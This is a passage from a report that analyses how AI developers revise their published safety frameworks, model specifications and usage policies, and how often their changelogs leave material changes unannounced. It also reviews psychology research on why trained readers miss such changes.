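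The reader also had to work out whether two of the five changes made the rules stricter or looser, because Anthropic did not say. One concerns how the company uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports, which are regular assessments of the dangers its models pose. Anthropic mentioned that topic in its changelog but did not explain whether the duty had become stricter. The other concerns which models Anthropic compares an internal model with when deciding whether a Risk Report must cover it. Anthropic did not mention this change in either the changelog or the version history.

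A careful reader can probably work out the direction of the change by comparing the struck-out words with the inserted ones. But this is only one short revision, which is weak evidence of how well readers would handle a redline of a long one.

### A new file under an old label

To compare two versions, someone first has to know that both exist. A company can replace a file without changing its address or version number, as Meta did in early 2025.

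Comparing file hashes is the standard way to detect a change in a document. A program computes the hash with a mathematical function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody has yet found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Someone who recorded the hash last month can therefore tell whether today's file is identical without having kept the old file, but they need the old file to find out what changed.

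Zhu stored a hash with each file in the collection and found that seven developers had replaced nine files without a new identifier. Zhu judged the differences immaterial in eight of the files. Anthropic had added a link in one file and removed a line from the table of contents in another. Google DeepMind had corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, and Microsoft had repaired broken characters. xAI had removed "AISI" from a list of organisations with which it had identified topics for a safety filter, but the sentence described past work, not a commitment.

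An alert on every changed hash would therefore have been false eight times out of nine. The ninth file, Meta's, contained both material edits in the group. One deleted "match or" from the statement of scope. The other changed the test for withholding a model, which had referred to "a catastrophic outcome" and now refers to "a threat scenario", Meta's term for a way such an outcome might come about. This edit replaces only a few words, but readers need Meta's definitions of both terms to know what the company would now refuse to release.

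Hashes can also reveal changes that a text comparison misses. Software that compares PDFs normally extracts the words and discards the rest. Google DeepMind replaced one file after correcting a link, and the link's destination does not appear in the extracted text. Missing such a change seems harmless when the link is in a footnote, but a developer can also put a requirement in a linked document.

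Sometimes the old text is no longer available. Anthropic's compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosted them. Readers can see Anthropic's account of what changed but can't check it against the earlier versions.

### OpenAI rewrites its Model Spec

OpenAI has made old versions of its Model Spec much easier to get. In February 2025 it put the document's source in a public GitHub repository, where it also keeps an archive of every version released since 12 February that year. It had a reason to make changes easy to track, because it warned in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would not publish a blog post about every update.

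The archive is most useful for edits that OpenAI considers too small to describe. In its note on the update of 18 August 2026, OpenAI listed several changes, including clearer rules on how models should relate to teenagers, and ended with "a few other small changes and copy edits". It had used similar phrases for the updates of October and December 2025. Readers can check whether the edits really are small by comparing the August text with the version before it. Line comparison works well here because most of the document stays in the same place.

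The next revision was much harder to compare. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the whole document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It also began calling the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". A comparison tool will mark every sentence that contains the new name, even if nothing else changed. Replacing "the assistant" with "GPT" in a copy of the old text before running the comparison prevents this.

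A diff can still reveal a good deal about a rewrite like this. The blogger thezvi used one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and reported that OpenAI had moved or reworded many passages piecemeal. OpenAI had written in its release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, that the update "retires most detailed style guidance". The diff identified some of that guidance, showing that sections telling the model to "love humanity" and "be curious" had shrunk. thezvi objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style, an objection a reader could not have made from OpenAI's summary alone.

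A line comparison can also reveal a small edit with a large effect. In September 2025, OpenAI added a principle that models should control and communicate the side effects of their actions, for instance by preferring reversible steps. In the October 2026 version, OpenAI moved this principle from root level to user level, so a user can explicitly override it. OpenAI did announce the move, and Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) includes it in a summary of the changelog on GitHub.

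The meaning of the move is still disputed. thezvi regretted it but reported an assessment from Opus, an Anthropic model, that it made no functional difference, given what users could already do. OpenAI's new text also includes a root-level rule that the model should treat side effects as real, even in what looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. The principle as a whole may therefore have become weaker in one respect and stronger in another, and a diff shows both passages without showing which matters more.

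A line comparison also can't show which old passage became which new one. The old Model Spec listed three sources of risk: misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. The new list, according to thezvi, consists of third-party manipulation, failures originating with GPT, and harmful instructions from users or developers. A diff would show three deletions and three additions, but OpenAI seems to have split and recombined the old categories. The 2025 text counted a model misled by instructions hidden in a website under "misaligned goals", and that case now seems to fall under third-party manipulation. The rest of that category appears to have joined execution errors under failures originating with GPT.

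Tracing would work better, but Zhu's codebook would need changes first. Commitments in a safety framework are about what the developer will do, whereas most rules in a model specification are about what the model should do. The codebook also has no dimension for authority level, so a coder would have to decide whether moving a rule from root to user level counts as a change in strength, actor or something else.

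thezvi concluded overall that the new Spec is much like the old one in philosophy and practice, with its absolute prohibitions unchanged. This may well be right, but thezvi was looking for what seemed new and important, and did not follow every rule to its new location. Even a full trace would describe only the text, not how the models behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admitted its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

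### Language models as coders

Tracing takes far more labour than running a diff. Zhu's coding sheet for twelve pairs of versions has 710 rows. Ryan Amos and colleagues gathered more than a million privacy policies from the Internet Archive for a 2021 study, which is too many to trace by hand. Anyone who wants to monitor many documents therefore needs to know whether language models can do the coding.

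Zhu used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 for the first round of coding, with the codebook as its only instructions. Comparing 2,130 quoted fields with the source texts guarded against invented quotations, though a model can quote a passage accurately and still code it wrongly. Next, Zhu reviewed 244 rows individually, spot-checked 45 of the rest and had the same model repeat the coding three times without seeing earlier codes. Two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, coded a sample of 50 rows.

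Coders can agree by chance, so Zhu measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this. The formula is α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The last column below covers only the rows where the coder had to decide whether the developer had announced a change, partially announced it or left it out.

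| Who agrees with whom | Material or not | Outcome | Announced or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three repeat runs with one another | 0.92 to 0.94 | 0.90 to 0.91 | 0.76 to 0.80 |
| Opus 5.5 with the final codes | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Sonnet 5.5 with the final codes | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Opus 5.5 with Sonnet 5.5 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The models were very consistent about whether a change was material and what had happened to the commitment, but much less consistent about whether the developer had announced the change. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, sets 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions, and both outside models fell below that. The estimates are rough because only 33 of the 50 rows involved this choice. For Opus 5.5, the 95% interval runs from 0.30 to 0.82.

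Nearly all the disagreement was over whether a change was "announced" or only "partially announced." Google DeepMind's claim to have "sharpened" its definitions, for example, is hard to classify because readers can tell from it which part of the document changed but not how. On whether the developer had left a change out entirely, the outside models matched the final codes for 94% of the rows.

A low alpha does not always mean poor coding. Zhu took 249 rows on which at least one repeat run had disagreed with the earlier codes, and had fresh copies of the model code everything again without seeing those codes. They matched on materiality 93% of the time, yet alpha was only 0.43, because 93% of these rows were material. Two coders who guessed at random in those proportions would agree about 87% of the time (0.93² + 0.07²) and disagree 13%. The actual disagreement of 7% is roughly half of that,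 which gives an alpha of a little under 0.5.

The repeat runs also helped to correct the earlier codes. OpenAI had committed to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models for testing. Zhu at first accepted the code "removed" for this commitment in version 2 of the company's framework. All three runs matched the commitment to a clause that leaves third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, so Zhu changed the code to "weakened". Over two rounds of such checks, Zhu changed 125 announcement codes, 43 outcome codes and 19 materiality codes.

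These high scores show that the models apply the codebook consistently, but not that they apply it correctly, because no person other than Zhu coded the documents independently. All the models came from Anthropic, whose own policy is among the documents, and models from one developer may well make the same mistakes. Nicholas Pangakis and colleagues argued in 2023 that researchers need to validate this kind of automated coding against human labels for each new task, because its accuracy varies so much.

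The agreement scores also don't test the method's first step, listing the commitments. Each repeat run received the list from the original pass, so if a promise in the old version was missing from that list, the later runs would have had no row for it. A regulator or company planning to use the method could check for such omissions with fairly little work by having two people list the commitments in a few pages without seeing the model's list, then counting how many of theirs it lacks.

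## How much AI developers leave out of their accounts of changes

After tracing every commitment from one version of a safety framework to the next, a reviewer can check how much of the change the developer disclosed. Zhu measures this with the silent revision rate, the share of material changes that a reader could not identify from the developer's own account. Over eight revisions, the rate was 64% on a strict reading and 30% on a lenient one.

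### Calculating the rate

For each material change, Zhu considers what someone would learn from the developer's account of that revision and nothing else. An employee's personal comments do not count as part of that account. Each change gets one of three codes:

- announced, if the reader would know that this commitment changed and in which direction
- partly announced, if the reader would know which commitment or group of commitments changed, but not how
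- silent, if the reader would not learn even that much

A general statement can count as an announcement if readers can tell which commitments it covers and which way they moved. If M is the number of material changes, P the number partly announced and S the number silent, then:

- strict rate = (S + P) / M
- lenient rate = S / M

The strict rate counts a vague mention of a change as no mention, while the lenient rate counts it as adequate. The two rates differ by P/M, the share of changes that the developer mentioned vaguely.

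In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the December 2023 "Beta" version of its Preparedness Framework with version 2. Zhu found 42 material changes, of which OpenAI announced 18, partly announced 14 and left out 10. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as left out, is (10 + 14) / 42, or 0.57. The lenient rate, which does not, is 10 / 42, or 0.24.

OpenAI's changelog for this revision had twelve numbered items. In item 11, OpenAI disclosed an uncomfortable change, that it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. But OpenAI did not mention in any of the items that it had weakened its commitment to give outside researchers and governments access for testing.

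Microsoft's statement about "adjusting the update cadence" is a partial announcement. The company had lengthened its review interval from six months to twelve, but "adjusting" could equally describe shortening it. The change therefore counts as silent only on the strict reading. Zhu originally coded it as announced but reconsidered after three repeat runs of the coding model all contradicted that label.

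### Eight revisions with an account

Only seven of the twelve developers with a safety framework have published more than one labelled version: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company. Together they have made nineteen revisions. Zhu traced twelve of these revisions, which produced 710 rows of commitments. xAI made four of the revisions Zhu traced and published no account of any of them, so they have no omission rate. The other eight are below.

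| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Announced | Partly | Silent | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | List | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
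| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | List | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| All eight | | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

No developer did well on the strict reading. Google DeepMind's update from 3.0 to 3.1 did best, but readers still could not tell from the changelog what had happened to nearly half of the changed commitments. Microsoft did worst, with six changelog items for 21 changes.

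Lists left out slightly less than prose did (61% against 70%, on the strict reading), but the difference could easily be chance. Of the 56 ways to label three of the eight revisions as prose, 13% give a gap at least as large as the real one. The number of separate items in an account seems to matter more than its length. Across the eight revisions, the strict omission rate has a rank correlation of −0.58 with the number of items and −0.24 with the number of words, though neither figure is firm with so few revisions. Google DeepMind's 358-word list for version 3.1 left out less than Anthropic's 14,274-word account of version 3.0.

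Five more of the nineteen revisions, all Anthropic's, came with a redline. They score zero automatically because a redline shows every edit. This scoring is generous, because readers of the redline for version 3.1 still had to work out the direction of two of the five material changes. Those two would count as silent on the strict reading if Anthropic had published only the accompanying prose.

### Weakened commitments

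Developers weakened, removed or relocated 230 (75%) of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially across the twelve traced revisions. The share stays between 67% and 78% when Zhu leaves out any one developer. It excludes 173 new commitments, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision, so it does not show that the frameworks became weaker overall. If the new commitments count as changes, the 230 make up a little under half of the total.

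Developers were also less open about weakenings. On the strict reading, 70% of them were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading the gap almost disappears, to 33% against 30%. The reason is visible once the partly announced changes have their own column:

| Type of change | Number | Announced | Partly announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or relocated | 187 | 30% | 37% | 33% |
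| Strengthened | 54 | 48% | 22% | 30% |
| Added | 151 | 38% | 35% | 27% |

Developers left out weakenings about as often as strengthenings. When they mentioned a strengthening, they usually made its direction clear, but more often than not they mentioned a weakening without giving its direction, as Microsoft did with "adjusting". The strict rate reflects this difference because it adds the last two columns together, but the lenient rate doesn't.

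The finding therefore depends on the distinction between "announced" and "partly announced", where the model coders agreed least. If a more lenient reader counted ten of the 69 partly announced weakenings as announced, the gap would fall from 18 points to 12. But the gap remained after Zhu's own recoding, although it was 25 points (75% against 50%) before the last two rounds of checks.

Zhu reports that a gap as large as 70% against 52% would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.022), but the test assumes that every change is independent, and changes in the same revision share an author and a changelog. The gap does run in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions. If each revision were a coin toss, seven or more would come out the same way about 7% of the time, so this result is only suggestive. Some of the margins are also tiny. Anthropic strengthened only four commitments in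 version 3.0, and if it had been vague about one more of them, the gap in that revision would have reversed.

### Weak points of the study

Zhu calls the lack of a second human coder the study's most important limitation, and has released the coding instructions so that someone else can do the second coding. A second coder is especially important because the person who settled the disputed codes had also designed the codebook and held the study's hypothesis.

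The lenient rate is particularly sensitive to judgement. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the rows on which the repeat runs had disagreed, mainly because Zhu recoded many changes from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, because it counts both codes as silent. A claim that developers hide half of their changes would have been defensible under the original codes but wrong under the revised ones.

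The rate of unannounced changes also depends on how finely the coder splits commitments. Suppose a revision makes two changes, and the developer announces one but not the other, a clause on security. The rate is 1 in 2, but it rises to 3 in 4 if the coder counts the security clause as three commitments. Zhu tested for this by grouping the changes into 170 sections and counting a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it. The strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. That rule is very forgiving, since one line in a changelog can make a whole section count as announced. Counting a section as unannounced when most of its changes are unannounced gives 58%.

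There are only eight revisions, and three of them (two by Anthropic and one by Meta) account for 63% of the changes. This does not distort the overall rate much, because a simple average of the eight strict rates is 66%.

Leaving out xAI matters more. xAI publishes no account of its changes, so it has no silent revision rate, and the headline figure therefore excludes the developer that discloses least. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71% and the lenient rate to about 43%.

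The study also doesn't compare AI developers with other industries, so it can't show whether 64% is high. Any summary leaves things out, and companies that revise hospital protocols or pipeline standards may describe their changes no better. A natural comparison would be the periodic reports that nuclear operators send to the NRC on changes they made without prior approval, though these cover changes that someone has already evaluated in writing.

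### Silence and intent

A high rate of omission does not show that anyone meant to hide anything. Zhu considers two explanations from sociology, and neither requires deliberate concealment.

One possible reason for omissions is what Diane Vaughan, in her book on the Challenger launch, called structural secrecy. In an organisation of specialised teams, nobody sees everything that the others have done. The people who write the changelog may describe the revision as they intended it, perhaps as a move to "less prescriptive" safeguards, without noticing every clause that changed. This would leave many gaps in the account, but it would not explain why weakenings should be left out more often than strengthenings.

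The other explanation is decoupling. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations keep up formal structures partly to satisfy outsiders, while their daily work goes on separately. Nils Brunsson later called a similar pattern organised hypocrisy. An organisation like this would advertise its new commitments and say less about the ones it had loosened.

Zhu concludes that structural secrecy fits the large number of vague, theme-by-theme announcements, and that decoupling fits the gap between weakenings and strengthenings. But that gap is only in the wording of the announcements. Outright omissions affect both almost equally, as structural secrecy predicts, so the evidence for decoupling is weaker than the difference between 70% and 52% suggests. Zhu also suggests a more innocent reason for the gap, that the people who write changelogs may be keen on the new measures they worked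 on.

None of this can show what happened in a particular revision. To find that out, it helps to look at cases where someone accused a developer of making a change quietly, and at what the developer had published.

### OpenAI and fine-tuned models

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, led their report on version 2 with OpenAI's decision to stop testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. OpenAI planned to deal with that risk through its terms of service and by monitoring use. Further down, they quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who wrote on X that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments." He had found that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, meaning models given further training for a particular purpose.

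The change is in a footnote. If a model falls below OpenAI's "High" capability threshold, versions that are fine-tuned, compressed or otherwise derived from it will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Adler's summary was slightly too broad, because the footnote allows exceptions and does not cover models derived from one that has reached High. But he was right that OpenAI had been quiet about the change. Zhu found no mention of the footnote in the changelog's twelve items and coded it as a silent weakening.

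Goldman and Kahn report no reply from OpenAI to Adler. The footnote is defensible because most fine-tuned versions of a weak model will also be weak, and testing all of them would take time away from the models that matter. This argument is less convincing for a model just below the threshold, since people fine-tune models to make them better at something. OpenAI could have made the case for the footnote in one line of the changelog.

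Adler's complaint was also milder than the quotation suggests. He wrote that he was "overall happy" to see the framework updated and that the work "wasn't strictly required". He could find the difference because OpenAI had published both versions.

### Anthropic changes a standard before applying it

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which become stricter as models become more dangerous. ASL-3 includes protection against the theft of a model's weights. On 14 May 2025, in version 2.2, Anthropic narrowed this requirement so that it no longer covered theft by an employee with access to "systems that process model weights". Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the ASL-3 safeguards.

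Anthropic published a redline of the revision and explained it. The company considered the change minor and described the excluded employees as "sophisticated insiders". It argued that the main danger at this level is that amateurs might get help with chemical or biological weapons, which has little to do with theft. It also argued that the risk from a model able to do the work of a junior AI researcher does not depend on theft.

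One critic nevertheless accused Anthropic of having "quietly weakened" the standard. The redline does not show how many employees have the access in question. If a large share of the technical staff do, the exception is large, and it might also cover criminals who break into an employee's account. The critic also doubted the argument about AI research, because a stolen model that speeds up research could help a less careful developer.

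The timing also raised the suspicion that Anthropic had relaxed the standard because it could not meet it. The timing does not prove this, since the company might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep. But outsiders could not check, because Anthropic judges its own compliance.

The change was not silent by the definitions used here, because Anthropic marked it and gave reasons. The critic objected that it came too late. A developer learns more about a model's risks as release approaches, so a late revision can be an honest response to better information. But it also leaves outsiders no time to object before the company relies on the new rule. A developer could meet this objection with a public comment period, but not with a better changelog.

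### The promise to define ASL-4

The release of Opus 4 led to a second dispute over a much older change. In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic had committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic was now treating a model as ASL-3 without having published a definition of ASL-4.

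An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had redefined the levels as sets of safeguards, so Anthropic no longer needed to define each one in advance. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its commitments whenever it liked, citing the requirement for board approval. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also included "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model is getting close to a threshold, and that the current policy had none.

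The outlet then had to clarify its article. Anthropic's version history page did not explicitly flag the removal of the promise, but a redline linked from the page discussed it. A reader commented that Anthropic had also recorded the change in the changelog at the end of version 2.1 and replaced the promise with a commitment to revisit its thresholds when it reached a new level.

This change was therefore closer to unnoticed than unannounced. A journalist looking for this exact change checked the most obvious page and did not find it there. Anthropic can fairly say that it disclosed the removal, but Obsolete has a fair argument that the company should have noted the withdrawal of such a prominent promise on the main page.

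The October 2024 revision that the spokesperson cited provides a better example of an omission. The 2023 policy committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of models if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Version 2.0 instead commits the company to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it cannot put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, and allows temporary measures that give the same assurance as those safeguards. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision, although it lists eleven items and runs to 4,710 words.

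### Anthropic's version 3.0

In February 2026, Anthropic again loosened its commitment to pause, and it announced the change prominently. Under version 2.2, it would not train a model as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place. Under version 3.0, it commits to delaying development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. That commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

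Anthropic gave its reasons at length. It wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable in the current environment", and it separately set out what it thought the whole industry should do. Because Anthropic published this argument, people who disagree with it can respond to the company's stated reasons.

Smaller changes got less attention. Zhu counts 86 material changes in the revision. On the strict reading 58 of them are silent, and 27 are silent even on the lenient one. For example, Anthropic had promised to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than ASL-2 but whose thresholds were not yet clear. The promise was arguably useful because it covered dangers that nobody had yet worked out how to measure. The list is absent from version 3.0, and the account does not mention its removal.

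Anthropic also did not mention moving its commitments on security audits to its compliance framework, where they are less detailed. In the old text, Anthropic expected independent checks of its threat models, audits of a sample of its security controls and test attacks by well-known outside experts. The new text refers to controls that are "regularly tested and independently reviewed", along with penetration tests and similar exercises.

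A third change was only partly announced. The old policy called for a full assessment when a model reached four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed (a measure of training effort that accounts for better methods), or after six months of other improvements. Version 3.0 replaces this with Risk Reports every three to six months. The announcement included the new schedule but not the removal of the compute trigger. A large increase in effective compute between two reports would therefore no longer trigger an assessment for that reason alone.

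This is the only revision since version 2.2 for which Anthropic did not publish a redline. A redline of such a thorough rewrite would have been mostly coloured text and hard to use. A list of the 86 changes would have been more useful, and Zhu argues that the law should require one.

### Anthropic drops a ban on voter targeting

Developers also publish usage policies, which set out what customers may do with a model. Zhu's study does not cover these policies, but they change in the same way. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) relaxed a broad ban on political content but still prohibited uses that "involve voter and campaign targeting". The policy itself prohibited "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data".

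The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* that took effect on 12 November 2026 omits that prohibition. Its section on democratic processes still forbids deceiving voters, impersonating candidates and suppressing turnout. A campaign that uses Claude and lawfully held data to write a different, truthful message for each voter no longer seems to break any rule in that section.

Anthropic announced the new policy on 8 October. In its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company wrote that most of the changes "are intended to clarify existing rules". The opening summary mentions high-risk uses, physical equipment and abuse of models, but not elections. A later section on political content is headed "Refocusing our elections section". Business Today reported the removal of the ban with an example of what this would allow, preparing voter information in different languages. That example does not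 appear in the policy's section on democratic processes, so Anthropic very probably disclosed the end of the ban in the update's elections section. If so, Anthropic announced the change, but under an introduction that would lead a hurried reader to expect clarifications.

Two other changes are easy to miss for the same reason. In *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, Rijo (2026) compared the old and new texts and found that automatically generated content for publication was no longer on the list of high-risk uses. Publishers had previously needed human review and a disclosure that AI was involved. Anthropic can also now act against customers if it suspects a violation, whereas the old wording was "if we learn that you have violated our Usage Policy". The opening summary describes the changes to high-risk uses as clarification and does not mention the new enforcement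 standard.

Much of the press focused on a different line in the policy, a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* explained that rule in detail and discussed whether AI systems might be conscious. It mentioned restrictions on election interference but not the dropped ban. Shanklin (2026) put the same rule in the headline, *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*. The summary line below it described Anthropic as "also tightening its election policy ahead of the midterms", although the policy had loosened its rules on voter targeting.

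## Why trained readers miss changes and what helps them notice

People can miss announced changes even when their lives depend on noticing them. On the night of 7 July 2017, an Air Canada crew approached San Francisco's airport, which had closed one of two parallel runways. The notice of the closure was on page 8 of the crew's 27-page flight release, but the pilots still expected to see two lit runways. They mistook the open runway for the closed one and lined up with the taxiway beside it, where four airliners were waiting to take off. They abandoned the landing less than 100 feet above the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, partly blamed the crew's ineffective review of the notices.

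The airport had announced the closure properly, so a fuller announcement would probably not have helped. In such cases, whether people notice a change depends on how they read.

### Looking without noticing

People usually notice a change if they see it happen, because sudden movement draws the eye. They do much worse if something interrupts their view, an effect that psychologists call change blindness. In *To See or Not to See*, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) alternated a photograph with an altered copy in which one object had vanished, moved or changed colour. Each picture appeared for 240 milliseconds at a time, followed by a blank screen for 80 milliseconds. Ten people watched until they could say what was changing.

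People needed an average of 7.3 alternations, about 5 seconds, to notice a change to something that others had mentioned when describing the scene. They needed 17.1 alternations, about 11 seconds, when nobody had mentioned it, even though these changes covered a larger area on average. Without the blanks, people needed only 1.4 alternations, less than a second. They also noticed the change much faster when a word on the screen named the changing object beforehand. The changes were therefore easy to see, but people had been looking elsewhere.

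Looking in the right place may not be enough either. *Failure to detect changes to people during a real-world interaction* (Simons and Levin, 1998) describes an experiment in which a man with a map stopped pedestrians on a university campus to ask for directions. Two people carrying a door walked between him and the pedestrian, and a different man took his place while the door blocked the pedestrian's view. Only 7 of the 15 pedestrians noticed, and all 7 were students of about the same age as the two men. When the same men dressed as construction workers, only 4 of 12 students noticed. One student who missed the swap explained that she had seen the man only as a construction worker.

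Readers can remember what a rule is about but forget its wording. Someone who remembers only that a policy has a clause about reviews can't tell from memory that "yearly" reviews have become "periodic" ones.

### Familiar text

In 1993, Meredyth Daneman and Murray Stainton tested the common belief that people are bad at proofreading their own work. Students spent half an hour writing an essay about student life. Twenty minutes later, they proofread their own essay, another student's essay that they had not seen, or another student's essay that they had first read without errors. A typical error was "student like" for "student life".

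The students found fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar ones. They found even fewer in another student's essay if they had already read the clean version. A reviewer who knows the approved text of a rule and then receives a slightly different one is in roughly the same position. Readers who know a text can predict the next words, so they rely less on the words on the page.

The evidence on familiarity is mixed. Betty Ann Levy had reported ten years earlier that knowing a passage could help people proofread it. Both studies concern mistakes, whereas a revised rule usually has no visible errors. Only a reviewer who knows the old rule could notice a difference from memory, so replacing everyone with people who are new to the text would not solve the problem.

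### Rare changes

People also miss things more often when there is rarely anything to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in displays of jumbled, overlapping, half-transparent pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also decided much sooner that nothing was there when tools were rare. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage searches, people look at fewer objects when targets are rare.

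The low-prevalence effect could occur because searchers become worse at telling a target from clutter, or because they want more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate these explanations. When targets were rare, searchers became much more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from clutter did not reliably change. Radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly from novices. The true effect is probably smaller than 1.8, because smaller studies tended to find larger effects, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

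The effect was also larger when searchers learned after every display whether they had been right. Document reviewers rarely learn what they have missed, so the effect may be weaker for them. They may even make the opposite mistake and see material changes where there are none. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without feedback and began to stretch a category as its members became rarer. A reviewer who seldom sees a material change could similarly start to count trivial edits, such as a moved comma, as material.

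People also tend to miss rare kinds of target more often than common ones. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports that rare lesions were no easier to miss than common ones, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

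In safety frameworks, the rarity of changes is mainly a problem for readers of small revisions. For example, Anthropic left most of its commitments unchanged in version 3.1 of its policy, so a reader checking them in order would mostly have found no changes. A complete rewrite has changes throughout, so its readers face different problems.

### From pictures to documents

The percentages in these experiments don't apply directly to documents. A person reviewing a policy can take all afternoon, reread a sentence and run a comparison tool, none of which the people watching the flickering photographs could do. But the gap between two versions of a policy may be six months instead of 80 milliseconds, and a reader without the old text has to rely on memory.

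A few experiments come closer by using text. In a 2004 study, Patrick Sturt and colleagues showed people a short passage twice, sometimes changing one word the second time. People noticed when "cider" became "music" but were more likely to miss a change to "beer", particularly when the sentence did not emphasise the drink. Anthony Sanford and colleagues found in 2006 that putting the word in italics helped people notice the change. In *On the noisy spatiotopic encoding of word positions during reading* (2020), Pegado and Grainger describe their earlier finding that people had more trouble noticing when two neighbouring words were swapped than when words were replaced by different ones.

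These results are worrying for anyone who reads rules, because a small difference in meaning can matter a great deal. "Will" and "may" are both short verbs that fit in the same place in a sentence, and sentences don't usually emphasise either one. However, the experiments used single words in short passages. A test using two versions of a forty-page safety policy would tell us much more about policy reviewers, and it would be cheap to run.

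### When experience gets in the way

Training helps people find what they have learned to look for, but they sometimes miss other things. In a 2013 study by Trafton Drew and colleagues, 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, to one of the scans. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, although most of those 20 had looked straight at it. The radiologists were still far better than untrained people at finding nodules. Experts reading a revised safety rule may likewise miss a change in a place where they were not taught to look.

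Experts also work from memory. For a 1990 NASA report on airline checklists, Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener observed flights and interviewed crews. They described how a pilot who has checked an item hundreds of times can come to see it in its usual position even when it is in a different one. A crash at Dallas in August 1988 shows the danger. As the Delta crew ran through the checklist before take-off, one pilot called out "flaps" and another gave the usual answer, that they were at 15 degrees with the green light on, but the flaps were not extended. The aircraft crashed just after leaving the ground, and 14 people died.

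That checklist had not changed, but the same habit defeats a revision. A pilot who answers from memory is following whichever version he learned.

Old knowledge can mislead people even when they are thinking hard. In January 1989, the left engine of a British Midland 737-400 failed, and the crew shut down the right one. The aircraft crashed near Kegworth, England, killing 47 people. The captain had inferred from the smoke and his knowledge of the air conditioning that the right engine was at fault. British investigators said this reasoning might have worked fairly well on other aircraft he had flown, but the 737-400 drew some of its cabin air from the left engine. A novice who knew less about air conditioning would not have had this reason to suspect the right engine.

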